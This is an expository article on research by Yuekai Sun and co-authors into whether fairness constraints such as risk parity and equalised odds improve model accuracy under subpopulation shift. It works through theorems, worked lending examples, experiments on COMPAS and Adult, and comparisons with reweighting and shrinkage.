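# Yuekai Sun and co-authors on fairness constraints and subpopulation shift

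## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A machine learning model often makes more mistakes on a group of people when its training data contain few members of that group. One remedy is a fairness constraint, a rule enforced during training that the model must perform equally well on every group. People usually defend such rules on moral grounds and expect them to reduce accuracy. In *There Is No Trade-Off*, Maity, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) considered models that do badly on a group because the training data contain few of its members. They asked whether enforcing equal performance during training would make such a model more accurate in the population where people use it.

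Subha Maity, Debarghya Mukherjee and Yuekai Sun wrote the paper in the University of Michigan's statistics department with Mikhail Yurochkin of IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. Maity was then a doctoral student whom Sun co-supervised, and has since joined the faculty of the University of Waterloo. According to Sun's *Curriculum Vitae*, Sun is an associate professor of statistics at Michigan and has directed its master's programme in data science since 2025. Sun is also a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models of MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, and an academic collaborator at Meta. Much of Sun's earlier work with Yurochkin concerned individual fairness, which requires that individuals who are similar by a stated measure receive similar predictions. The work on groups starts instead from Sun's view that algorithmic biases often come from a mismatch between training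 data and the world, which makes them "statistical problems that admit statistical solutions".

### Faces and loans

The best-known case comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that infer a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In two widely used collections of face images, 79.6% and 86.2% of the subjects were lighter-skinned. These collections were benchmarks, not the vendors' training data, so they make the scarcity explanation plausible but don't prove it. The error rates are also out of date. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts that the vendors updated their systems after the audit and substantially narrowed the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women.

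Newer systems also have performance gaps between groups, and the group they serve worst is sometimes unexpected. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) tested how well nine open models that handle both text and images judge whether two photographs show the same person. On one of their two benchmarks, Caucasian faces had the highest error rate in five of the eight models that produced usable scores. Studies of dedicated face recognition systems have more often found the highest error rates among darker-skinned groups. Researchers therefore need to measure which group a model serves worst, and scarce training data are only one possible cause of the gap.

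Maity and colleagues introduce their mathematical setup with a second example, predicting loan defaults. Each record is one loan. The inputs may include the borrower's credit history, income and outstanding debts. The label records whether the borrower defaulted, and a further attribute, such as gender or race, records the borrower's group. A lender's past customers might come mostly from one group, while its new branches open where the other group is larger. The lender would then be using a model trained on its past customers to predict defaults among the new ones.

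### Training mix and target mix

The *training distribution* is the population that the training data come from, and the *target distribution* is the population in which the model will be used. *Subpopulation shift* is a change in the proportions of groups between the two, while the data within each group stay the same. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, give a medical example in which a risk model is trained on patients at academic medical centres, where a minority group makes up 10% of the data, and then used in a region where that group makes up 30% of the population. Members of the minority group are similar in both places, and only their share differs.

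In covariate shift, a related notion, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Subpopulation shift allows that relation to differ between groups, as long as it stays fixed within each group.

A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction, and a model's *risk* is its average loss. The simplest loss function, 0-1 loss, assigns 1 to a wrong prediction and 0 to a right one, so the risk is the error rate. A model's *risk profile* is the list of its risks, one for each group. For a model h and two groups, 0 and 1, the risk profile is the pair (R₀(h), R₁(h)), where Rₐ(h) is the average loss of h among members of group a.

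A single accuracy figure hides this list, which is the complaint of *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026) about the testing of police face recognition. The figure and the list have a simple relation, however. If group 0 makes up a share p₀ of the population and group 1 a share p₁, then

overall risk of h = p₀ × R₀(h) + p₁ × R₁(h).

For example, a model might err on 5% of majority borrowers and 25% of minority borrowers. In a population of 900 majority and 100 minority borrowers, it makes 45 mistakes on the first group and 25 on the second, so its error rate is 70 out of 1,000, or 7%. In a population of 700 and 300, it makes 35 and 75 mistakes, and its error rate is 11%. The error rate rises because the groups' weights change, even though the model and its risk profile stay the same.

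The theory depends on the risk profile staying the same while the group weights change. Maity and colleagues assume directly that every model has the same risk profile on the training distribution as on the target distribution. This is slightly weaker than the definition of subpopulation shift, because it requires only that the average loss within each group match, and the group's data can otherwise differ.

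### What it means to perform equally

*Risk parity* requires a model to have the same risk on every group, R₀(h) = R₁(h). It resembles the older criterion of demographic parity, but it equalises risk rather than the rate of positive predictions. It does not limit how large the common risk may be, so a model with a 40% error rate on every group satisfies it. Öztürk and colleagues observed that some models with poor overall accuracy looked fair because their error rates were high on every group.

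*Conditional risk parity* requires that risk be equal across groups among people who share another attribute. The attribute is often the true label. For loans, that means comparing defaulters in one group with defaulters in the other, and doing the same for those who repaid. The attribute can also be an ordinary feature, such as department in Maity and colleagues' example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but a comparison within departments showed a small bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to more selective departments.

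*Equalised odds*, a standard criterion in the fairness literature, demands equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. With 0-1 loss and a yes-or-no label, it is the same thing as conditional risk parity given the label. To see this, write out the conditional risks. Among borrowers who repaid, the model errs exactly when it predicts a default, so its risk on the repayers of a group is that group's false positive rate. Among defaulters it errs exactly when it predicts repayment, so its risk there is the false negative rate. Equal conditional risks are therefore equal false positive and false negative rates. (With three or more possible labels the two come apart: equalised odds still implies conditional risk parity, but two groups can have the same error rate while the model confuses them with different wrong labels.)

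Conditional risk parity does not imply risk parity. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of repayers and misses 40% of defaulters in both groups, so equalised odds holds. If 10% of the majority default, the model's error rate on the majority is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%. If 30% of the minority default, its error rate on the minority is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%.

The finer list can be useful when the mix of labels within a group changes. Suppose the default rate in one group rises from 10% to 30% between training and use, while defaulters and repayers each look as they did before. By the same arithmetic, the group's error rate rises from 13% to 19%, so a profile with one entry per group changes, while a profile with one entry for each pair of group and label does not. The overall risk is again an average of the entries, weighted by the share of people in each pair. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional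 Prior Probability Shift* (2026) covers this kind of change and finds that equalised odds carries over to the new population, while demographic parity can drift substantially.

Real audits do not always fit one definition. In 2019 NIST, the US standards institute, reported that most face recognition algorithms varied between demographic groups in how well they matched two images of the same person. Maity and colleagues read NIST's comparison of error rates as an implicit use of risk parity. But the table in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, separates the rate of failing to link two photos of one person from the rate of falsely linking photos of different people. Each rate covers only one kind of pair, so equality of these rates across groups looks closer to conditional risk parity.

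### Why the question needs a shift

Ordinary training searches for the *unconstrained model*, which has the lowest average loss, or risk, on the training distribution. The *constrained model* has the lowest training risk among the models that satisfy the fairness constraint. Both come from the same set of allowed models, such as all neural networks of a given design.

If the training and target distributions are the same, the constraint cannot help, because it only removes models from the collection. The best remaining model can be no better than the best model in the full collection. At best, the constraint leaves that model in place and does no harm. Maity and colleagues suspect that this familiar trade-off is the main reason practitioners so seldom adopt fairness methods.

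The theory of Maity and colleagues concerns true averages over a population. A developer has only a sample, and a model can overfit by learning the accidents of that sample. A fairness constraint may then help for a reason unrelated to the theory, by limiting how closely the model fits the sample. *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free*, a 2021 poster, reports fair models that overfitted less than the usual kind and were both more accurate and fairer. This effect is real, but it arises in small samples, and the theory excludes it by using population averages.

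Shift makes the argument fail at a different step, because the unconstrained model minimises the average with the training weights, while the lender cares about the average with the target weights. The *target optimum* is the allowed model with the lowest risk on the target distribution. Maity and colleagues call it the Bayes model, although in statistics that name usually refers to the best of all possible predictors, not just the best of those allowed.

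To illustrate the gap with invented numbers, suppose the lender can choose among only three models, and the minority supplies 10% of the training data but will make up 30% of future borrowers.

| Model | Error on majority | Error on minority | Training average (90/10) | Target average (70/30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 5% | 25% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Constrained model (risk parity) | 9% | 9% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
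| Target optimum | 8% | 10% | 8.2% | 8.6% |

Ordinary training picks the first model because a minority of 10% has little effect on the average error. Risk parity rules out the first and third models, leaving the second. The constraint therefore raises error by two percentage points on the training distribution but lowers it by two on the target distribution. If the only model with equal errors had erred on 12% of each group, the constraint would have raised error on both distributions.

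The constrained model in the table still falls 0.4 points short of the target optimum, and it could not have exceeded that optimum, because the deletion argument applies to the target average as well as to the training average. Asiaee and Aryan define the price of fairness as the lowest target risk under the constraint minus the lowest target risk without it, and this difference is never negative. So when a constraint raises accuracy, the gain is relative to a model that minimised the training average instead of the target average. One can also try to minimise the target average directly by reweighting, which means counting some groups' training examples more heavily so that the training mix resembles the target mix, but this requires some knowledge of the target mix.

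### From an assertion to a question

Over time, Sun and co-authors gave more attention to cases where enforcing fairness can hurt performance. They posted the first version of their paper in November 2020 as "There is no trade-off: enforcing fairness can improve accuracy". Its abstract mentioned only the benefit, that enforcing fairness may improve performance on unbiased test data when the problem comes from sampling bias in the training data. The first version only implied the possibility of harm, in a closing discussion that described the set of target distributions for which a constraint improves accuracy and left the structure of that set to future work.

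In October 2021 they revised the paper and turned the title into a question. The version at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, is *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2021). Its abstract first describes scenarios in which the constraint fails to improve performance in the target population or worsens it, then gives the exact conditions under which the constraint yields the target optimum. They also replaced "unbiased test data" with "target domain" in the abstract. The newer wording fits the mathematics better because the argument only requires the mix of a lender's future customers to differ from the mix in the training data, and those customers need not be a fair sample.

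## When a fairness constraint raises or lowers accuracy

With two groups, the effect of risk parity on target accuracy depends on the majority group's share of the target distribution. Theorem 3.2 of Maity and colleagues gives the share at which the constraint switches from raising accuracy to lowering it. The theorem assumes that risk profiles are the same in the training and target distributions, but it does not require the target optimum to be fair.

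### The threshold for two groups

Write u₁ for the unconstrained model's risk on the majority and u₀ for its risk on the minority. The constrained model has the same risk on both groups, e. If the majority makes up a share p of the target distribution, the two models have these target risks:

unconstrained: p × u₁ + (1 − p) × u₀

constrained: p × e + (1 − p) × e = e

The constraint harms when the first risk is no larger than the second. (The theorem counts a tie as harm.) The first line equals u₀ − p × (u₀ − u₁), so solving for p gives the condition for harm:

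p ≥ (u₀ − e) / (u₀ − u₁)

Suppose the unconstrained model has a risk of 0.10 on the majority and 0.30 on the minority, and the constrained model has a risk of 0.18 on both. The threshold for the majority's share of the target distribution is (0.30 − 0.18) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.6. If the majority's share is 80%, the unconstrained model's risk is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14, and the constraint raises it to 0.18. If its share is 50%, the unconstrained model's risk is 0.20, and the constraint lowers it to 0.18.

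The training mix always lies on the side of the threshold where the constraint does harm, because no model has a lower training risk than the unconstrained one. So in this example the majority must supply at least 60% of the training data. If it supplies 90%, its share could fall to 61% in the target distribution and the constraint would still do harm. The constraint helps only if the shift towards the minority is large enough to carry the mix past the threshold.

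A developer can estimate u₁, u₀ and e from training data because the shift leaves them unchanged. Beyond that, the developer needs to know only whether the majority's share of the target population is above or below the threshold, not the full target mix.

The constrained model can also be worse for both groups. If its common risk were 0.35, the threshold would be (0.30 − 0.35) / 0.20 = −0.25. The majority share always exceeds a negative threshold, so the constraint lowers accuracy whatever the mix of the two groups. This happens when no allowed model can equalise the risks without making more mistakes on both groups.

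The published theorem names demographic parity as the constraint, but its proof uses risk parity, the equality of the two risks. The theorem also doesn't state the assumption that the unconstrained model has the higher risk on the minority. The proof, in the *Appendix of "Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?"* (Maity, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), needs this assumption because its last step divides by u₀ − u₁.

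If the majority has the higher risk, the inequality reverses. Suppose the majority makes up 80% of the training data, the unconstrained risks are 0.20 for the majority and 0.10 for the minority, and the constrained risk is 0.19. The formula gives a threshold of 0.9, so the constraint reduces accuracy at the training share of 80% and improves it only if the majority grows to more than 90%.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) partly supports the unstated assumption. It considers two groups and a misleading feature that matches the label in one group and contradicts it in the other. As the majority's share of the training data grows, the minority's risk minus the majority's risk never falls. So if a 50/50 training mix would give equal risks, the minority never has the lower risk once it is outnumbered.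 The proof uses only the fact that each model minimises its own weighted average of the two groups' risks, so the conclusion is not limited to cases with a misleading feature. The assumption can fail when the majority is harder to predict to begin with.

With three or more groups, a single group's share is not enough to determine whether the constraint lowers target risk. That depends on the constrained model's risk minus the unconstrained model's risk in each group. The constraint lowers target risk when the average of these differences, weighted by the target weights, is negative.

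### Why risk parity can cancel any change in group shares

Theorem 3.2 compares the constrained model with the unconstrained one. Maity and colleagues also show that, under risk parity, the constrained model is as good as the target optimum whenever that optimum has equal risks on all groups, regardless of the size of the shift.

This happens because a change of mix affects a model's overall risk only through the gap between its group risks. For two groups, Kim and colleagues show that the change in overall risk equals the change in one group's share times the gap. In the example above, the minority's share rises by 0.30 between the two target mixes and the gap is 0.20, so the unconstrained model's risk rises by 0.06, from 0.14 to 0.20. For any number of groups, they show that the change is at most the size of the shift (half the sum of the absolute changes in shares) times the difference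 between the highest and lowest group risk. A model with equal group risks therefore has the same overall risk at every mix.

Equal-risk models therefore rank the same on training data as on target data. Constrained training picks the equal-risk model with the lowest training risk, which also has the lowest target risk of any equal-risk model. If the model with the lowest target risk overall has equal group risks, constrained training finds it or another model with the same risk profile. This holds even if the minority makes up 1% of the training data and half of the target population, provided the developer has enough data to know the group risks.

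A graph shows the same point and also works for the harder cases. Each model is a point, with its majority risk on the horizontal axis and its minority risk on the vertical axis. For a given mix, all models with the same overall risk lie on a straight line, and training finds the model where the line closest to the origin touches the region of available models. A majority weight of 80% gives a steep line, while equal weights give a line at 45 degrees. When the mix changes, the line tilts and may touch the region at a different point, so the unconstrained model can miss the target optimum.

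Models with equal risk in both groups lie on the diagonal through the origin. Moving from group weights of (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5) changes the weights by (−0.3, +0.3), which is perpendicular to the diagonal. If a model has risk e in each group, its overall risk therefore changes by −0.3e + 0.3e = 0. The same cancellation occurs with any number of groups, because the weights always sum to one and so their changes sum to zero.

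If the target optimum has unequal risks, the constraint excludes it, as in the earlier loan example. Constrained training still finds the best of the equal-risk models, and with two groups, Theorem 3.2 determines whether that model beats the unconstrained one. Asiaee and Aryan describe any gains as an accidental correction of the group mix.

### Conditional risk parity and the share of each label

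Conditional risk parity given the label allows a fair model to have two different risks, r₀ on people with label 0 and r₁ on people with label 1, as long as each is the same in every group. The overall risk of such a model is

(share with label 0) × r₀ + (share with label 1) × r₁

The group shares have dropped out, but the label shares remain. If the label shares are the same in training and target, fair models rank in the same order under both distributions. The argument for risk parity then applies again, so constrained training recovers the target optimum whenever that optimum is fair. This result, Corollary 4.4 of Maity and colleagues, holds for any change in the proportions of groups within a label, as long as the label's total share stays fixed.

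Two examples illustrate the condition. In both, each of the four combinations of group and label makes up a quarter of the target distribution. In the first, the training set has few minority examples with either label. In the second, the training set matches the target except that half of the minority's positive examples (those with label 1) are missing.

| Group and label | Target | Minority scarce | Half of minority positives missing |
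|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, label 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.286 |
| Minority, label 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.286 |
| Majority, label 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.286 |
| Minority, label 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.143 |
| **Total with label 1** | **0.50** | **0.50** | **0.429** |

The first training set has the larger imbalance between groups, since the minority's share is 20% instead of 50%. Corollary 4.4 still applies because label 1 makes up half the data. In the second training set, the minority's share is about 43%, much closer to the target, but the share of label 1 has also fallen to 43%, so the corollary no longer guarantees recovery.

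Maity and colleagues' leading example of label bias is a process that discards positive examples from the minority group with probability β. But their formula multiplies the share of these examples by β, which makes β the probability of keeping one. The two readings agree only at β = 0.5, the case in the table. Under either reading, losing positives from one group alone always lowers the overall share of positives, so Corollary 4.4 does not cover this example and the more general Theorem 4.3 is needed.

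### A fair target optimum is not enough

When the share of each label differs between the training data and the target population, training with the constraint can select the wrong fair model, even though the best model for the target population is fair. Suppose a lender has three models, and label 1 marks a default. Defaulters make up half of the target population but only 10% of the training data.

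| | Majority, label 0 | Minority, label 0 | Majority, label 1 | Minority, label 1 | Training risk | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training weight* | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.03 | | |
| *Target weight* | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | | |
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| Model C | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.082 | 0.230 |

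Unconstrained training picks model C, which has the lowest training risk. Model C is slightly unfair because its error rate on repayers is 2% in the majority and 10% in the minority. Conditional risk parity rules it out and leaves A and B. Constrained training then picks B because it has about half the training risk of A. Model B misses 60% of defaulters, but defaulters are so rare in the training data that these errors add little to its training risk.

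In the target population, A is the best of the three and is perfectly fair. The constraint nevertheless raises the lender's error rate from 23% to 32.5%, because it equalises the groups within each label but does not correct the training data's understatement of how much defaulters will matter.

The failure depends on how rare defaulters are in the training data. If their share is q, model B has a training risk of 0.05 × (1 − q) + 0.60 × q, while model A always has 0.20. Model B has the lower risk only when q is below about 27%. In the training data that lost half of the minority's positives, q is 43%, and constrained training picks A. Unconstrained training also picks A, which has a risk of 0.200 compared with 0.206 for C. In that case, training still picks the target optimum despite a change in label shares that Corollary 4.4 does not allow for.

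### The exact condition

Theorem 4.3 identifies every shift from which conditional risk parity recovers the target optimum. It makes three assumptions:

- The set of available risk profiles is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. A developer can arrange this by allowing randomised models. A model that uses A for half of all applicants, chosen at random, and B for the rest has a risk profile halfway between theirs.
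- Every model has the same risk profile on the training distribution as on the target distribution.
- The target optimum satisfies the constraint. If there are several optima, all of them must.

Let P be the list of target shares, with one entry for each pair of group and label, and let Q be the corresponding list for training. Write F for the set of fair risk profiles, F⊥ for all lists of numbers perpendicular to F, and Π for projection onto F. If R* is the risk profile of the target optimum, constrained training recovers R* if and only if

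Π(P − Q) − P ∈ N(R*) + F⊥

The remaining symbol, N(R*), is the normal cone of the set of available profiles at R*. In *First-order optimality conditions*, lecture notes for an MIT optimisation course, Gabriele Farina (2025) describes the normal cone at a point as the directions that point away from the set. More exactly, a direction belongs to the cone if it makes a right or obtuse angle with every line from the point to another member of the set. At a point inside the set, the cone contains only zero. At a point on a smooth edge, it contains only one direction, perpendicular to the edge, and at a corner it contains a range of directions.

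The cone matters because it shows when a point is optimal. A risk profile R minimises the average with weights Q exactly when −Q lies in the normal cone at R, since moving from R to any other available profile then cannot lower the average. (The appendix by Maity and colleagues drops the minus sign when it states this general fact, but the proof of Theorem 4.3 has the right sign.)

A fairness constraint adds more permitted directions. In a companion lecture, *More on normal cones, and a first taste of duality* (2025), Farina shows that where several flat-sided constraints meet, their normal cones add up. The same rule holds for curved sets under a mild regularity condition. The normal cone of the fair set F is F⊥, because moving perpendicular to F takes one straight out of it. So R* solves the constrained training problem exactly when

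−Q ∈ N(R*) + F⊥

This is equivalent to the theorem's condition. We can write −Q as −P + (P − Q) and split the shift P − Q into a part inside F and a part perpendicular to F. The perpendicular part belongs to F⊥, so dropping it does not affect whether the condition holds. This leaves Π(P − Q) − P, the expression in the theorem.

Read this way, the theorem is close to a restatement of its conclusion: constrained training finds the target optimum when the target optimum solves the constrained training problem. Its value lies in the split, because the two parts of the shift behave so differently. The numbers for the three lending models show this, with the entries in the same order as in the table:

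- whole shift, P − Q: (−0.35, −0.05, +0.18, +0.22)
- part inside F: (−0.20, −0.20, +0.20, +0.20)
- part perpendicular to F: (−0.15, +0.15, −0.02, +0.02)

Projection onto F averages the two groups' entries within each label, so the perpendicular part is the change in group proportions within each label. For any fair model this part contributes −0.15r₀ + 0.15r₀ − 0.02r₁ + 0.02r₁ = 0, and it would contribute zero even if it were much larger. Maity and colleagues say that the constraint "soaks up" this part. The part inside F is the change in label shares, here from 10% defaulters to 50%, and the constraint has no effect on it. When the part inside F is zero, the condition reduces to one that R* satisfies because it is the target optimum, which proves Corollary 4.4.

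How small the remaining part must be depends on the shape of the set near R*. If the fair models form a corner there, the optimum stays the same over a range of label shares. For example, if the only fair models are A, B and random mixtures of the two, A remains the choice until defaulters fall below 27% of the training data. If the fair models form a smooth curve, any change in label shares moves the optimum at least slightly, so exact recovery requires identical label shares. A small change then reduces accuracy only a little, but it still counts as a failure under the theorem, which covers only exact recovery.

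A developer also cannot check the condition from training data alone, because it depends on the target shares P and the target optimum's risk profile R*, which itself depends on P. Corollary 4.4 assumes less, replacing the full list with unchanged label shares, but it still requires the target optimum to be fair. A developer who knew P could verify all of this, but could also reweight the training data instead.

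## Experiments, and whether reweighting or larger models achieve the same

Maity and colleagues tested the constraint on simulated data and on two public datasets. All three tests follow Corollary 4.4, so group shares change between training and target while label shares stay fixed. In each test, they trained one model under a tight equalised-odds constraint and a baseline under a constraint too loose to have any effect. They measured both models' accuracy on the training distribution and on a target distribution with groups of equal size.

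Both models came from the reductions method, which turns constrained training into a series of ordinary training problems. Each round fits a simple classifier, here logistic regression, and then gives more weight to the errors that keep the groups unequal. The final model is an ensemble that picks one of the fitted classifiers at random for each prediction. Randomised models of this kind make the theorem's convexity assumption hold.

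A tolerance sets how far the groups' error rates may diverge. Maity and colleagues set it to 0.1 for the constrained model (0.02 on one dataset, Adult) and to 10 for the baseline. Two rates can't differ by more than 1, so a tolerance of 10 has no effect. They used an ensemble as the baseline rather than plain logistic regression because an ensemble can represent more models than a single classifier can, and that alone might have produced a gain. They also switched off early stopping so that both models trained for the same number of rounds. The accuracy figures below summarise 100 runs unless a single run is mentioned.

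### Simulated groups

Each simulated person has two features, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depends on the person's group and label. In the target distribution, each of the four combinations of group and label makes up 25%. In the training distribution, each of the two minority combinations makes up between 1% and 25%, so the minority group makes up between 2% and 50% overall. The two labels are always equally common in training.

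The constrained model's target accuracy hardly changed over this range, as Corollary 4.4 predicts, and it stayed above the baseline's until the two distributions coincided. When each minority combination had a share of 1%, the baseline misclassified every minority member with label 0. These people make up a quarter of the target distribution, so the baseline's target accuracy was close to 75%. The baseline was even less accurate at a share of 5%, because the minority examples acted as outliers and caused additional errors.

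The baseline could do better than the constrained model on the training distribution when the minority combinations had shares of 10% or less. In one run at 10%, the constraint raised target accuracy by three percentage points and lowered training accuracy by one.

### COMPAS and Adult

COMPAS is a dataset of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. Maity and colleagues divided the defendants into four groups by sex and race (white or non-white). In each run they trained on 70% of the records and held out 30% as a sample of the training distribution. To create the target, they took a subset of the held-out records in which the four groups had equal shares and the label shares were unchanged. They repeated the procedure on Adult, a dataset of census records in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

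| Dataset | Model | Accuracy on target | Accuracy on training distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Constrained | 0.652 ± 0.013 | 0.660 ± 0.009 |
| COMPAS | Baseline | 0.634 ± 0.011 | 0.668 ± 0.010 |
| Adult | Constrained | 0.852 ± 0.004 | 0.843 ± 0.003 |
| Adult | Baseline | 0.848 ± 0.005 | 0.847 ± 0.003 |

On COMPAS, the constraint gains 1.8 points on the target and loses 0.8 on the training distribution. On Adult, the gain and loss are both 0.4. Maity and colleagues do not define the ± figures. If they are standard deviations across runs, the COMPAS gain is about 1.5 standard deviations and the Adult gain is at most one, so either model could score higher on a single split of the Adult data.

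These numbers also show how large the shift must be for the constraint to improve accuracy. With a fixed risk profile, accuracy changes linearly as the mix moves from the training shares to the target shares. On COMPAS, the constraint's effect goes from −0.8 to +1.8 points and crosses zero about 31% of the way. On Adult, it crosses zero halfway. If the target population had moved only a quarter of the way towards equal groups, the constraint would have lowered accuracy on both datasets.

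Maity and colleagues built these targets to meet the theorem's conditions. They kept the label shares fixed and drew the target from the same held-out records, so only the mix changed. They argue that equal group shares make the target optimum fair, provided outcomes are about equally noisy in every group. The results therefore support the theorem where its conditions roughly hold, but they are not evidence about shifts that occur naturally. Maity and colleagues justify choosing a balanced target by saying they expect future data to be closer to it as society becomes less unjust, but the experiments do not test that forecast.

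### Reweighting as the alternative

The main objection to these comparisons is that the baseline trained on the wrong mix of groups without correcting for it. A developer who knows each group's share of the target population can correct the mix by multiplying the loss on each example by its group's target share divided by that group's share of the training data. If the minority makes up 5% of the training data and 50% of the target population, each minority example gets a weight of 10 and each majority example a weight of about 0.53.

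With unlimited data, the weighted average loss equals the target risk, so reweighted training reaches the target optimum. A constrained model can at best match it.

Reweighting and the fairness constraint are closely related, because the optimality condition behind Theorem 4.3 implies that the constrained model also solves an unconstrained problem with different weights. These weights keep the label shares of the training data but change the group shares within each label, and some of them can be negative. Reweighting takes its weights from the target shares, whereas the constraint's weights result from equalising error rates on the training data.

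The best argument for the constraint is that it does not need the target shares. A lender opening branches in a new region may not know who will apply there. To use the constraint, though, the lender has to assume that the best model for the new region is fair and that the share of defaulters will stay about the same.

Reweighting is also noisy when a group is small. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training records come from the minority and the target mix is 50/50. Reweighting gives half the total weight to those 50 people, which makes the estimated risk about as noisy as one based on 190 equally weighted records. The constraint doesn't fully avoid this problem, because it depends on minority error rates estimated from the same 50 people. If 10 of them have label 1 and the model misclassifies 3 of those 10, the estimated false negative rate is 30%, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

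### Correcting part of the way

Asiaee and Aryan propose a compromise between full reweighting and none. Let λ be the weight on the minority during training, t its target share and s its share of the training data. Let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of minority and majority examples. They bound the expected difference between the trained model's target risk and that of the target optimum by

A × (λ − t)² + B × (λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₀)

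The first term is the bias from training on the wrong mix, and it disappears when λ equals t. The second is the noise from having few examples, and it is smallest when λ equals s, which means no reweighting at all. The constant A depends on how differently the two groups would change the model at the target optimum. If the same model is best for both groups, A is zero and reweighting only adds noise. The sum of the two terms is smallest at

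λ* = (1 − γ) × t + γ × s, where γ = b / (A + b) and b = B × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

Statisticians call this kind of partial correction *shrinkage*. In the example with 50 minority records, s is 5% and t is 50%. If A equaled b, γ would be one half and the best weight on the minority would be 27.5%. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, b would fall to a tenth and γ to 1/11, and the best weight would rise to about 46%. With unlimited data, the best weight would reach the target share.

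The bound assumes a smooth, convex loss and a penalty on large parameters, so it covers regularised logistic regression but not neural networks. Its proof treats the model trained with weight λ as if that model minimised the target risk, and so omits a term. Restoring the term changes the constants but keeps the trade-off between bias and noise. The constants are unknown in practice anyway, and Asiaee and Aryan mostly choose γ by trying eleven values between 0 and 1 and keeping the one with the lowest target-weighted loss on held-out data.

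One simulation used 2,000 examples, with a minority share of 10% in the training data and 50% in the target data. The best weight was about 0.30. The average log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, was 0.542 with that weight, 0.551 with no correction and 0.556 with full reweighting. Full reweighting did slightly worse than no correction, but these differences are small compared with the spread of about 0.04 across 20 runs.

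Asiaee and Aryan then used Adult to show how an uncorrected baseline can make a fairness method look good. Women made up 5% of 1,000 training records and half of the target. A model trained with a fairness penalty scored 76.2% on the target and the plain baseline 74.8%, so the penalty seemed to add 1.4 points. The shrinkage-corrected baseline scored 77.5%, 1.3 points higher than the penalised model.

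This test provides little evidence about the constraint that Maity and colleagues enforced, because the penalty targets demographic parity, which requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group. On Adult, that means predicting a high income for equal proportions of men and women. If more men than women have high incomes, a perfectly accurate model violates demographic parity but satisfies equalised odds, because it makes no errors in either group. The accuracy lost by enforcing demographic parity therefore doesn't indicate how much would be lost by enforcing equalised odds.

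The plain baseline's score of 74.8% is also hard to reconcile with the other Adult tests in the same paper. In all the tests below, women make up half of the target, and the figures are target accuracy in per cent.

| Women in training data | Training records | Plain baseline | Full reweighting | Shrinkage | Fairness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | not stated | 82.9 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 78.8 |
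| 5% | 1,000 | 74.8 | not reported | 77.5 | 76.2 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 82.3 | 81.8 | 82.4 | not reported |

The plain baseline scored 82.3% with the same number of records and a more extreme shift, and 81.5% with only 200 records. Asiaee and Aryan do not explain the drop at 5%, and the penalty's apparent benefit depends on it. When women made up 30% of the training data, the penalised model was about four points behind the plain baseline. The experiment is weak evidence of how often an uncorrected baseline misleads in practice, though the mathematical case for a reweighted baseline does not depend on it.

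Neither paper compares an equalised-odds constraint with a reweighted model on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the 1.8-point gain on COMPAS reweighting would have achieved. Asiaee and Aryan's COMPAS test suggests it could be a good part. When Black defendants made up 10% of the training data and half of the target, shrinkage raised accuracy from 65.2% to 66.8%. But Asiaee and Aryan used different groups and only two input features, so the two gains are not directly comparable.

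### Larger models

Both reweighting and constraints can lose their effect when a model is *overparametrised*, meaning large enough to fit its training data perfectly. Such a model has zero loss on every training example, so multiplying the losses by weights changes nothing. Its training error rates are also equal across groups, so a constraint requiring them to be equal is already satisfied. Its error rates on new people can still differ greatly between groups.

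Researchers have disagreed about whether larger models help minorities. Sagawa, Raghunathan, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied data with a misleading feature that matches the label for most people. When training gave extra weight to minority groups, models larger than needed to fit the training data perfectly made more errors on the worst-served group, even as average error fell. Without the extra weight, that group's error was high at every model size. Another team later ran more extensive experiments without extra weight and found that larger models either helped the worst-served group or did not harm it.

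Sun and co-authors looked for a theoretical explanation. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, consider a majority and a minority whose features have the same distribution but relate differently to the outcome. Because the features contain no information about group membership, a model has to make the same prediction for people with the same features, whichever group they belong to.

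Suppose a one-unit increase in a feature raises the outcome by 1 unit in the majority and lowers it by 1 unit in the minority, and the majority supplies 80% of the data. With plenty of data, a linear model learns the average slope, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The correct slope for the minority is −1, so for a minority member whose feature value is 1, the model is off by 1.6. Its squared error is 2.56, compared with 1 for a model that ignores the feature.

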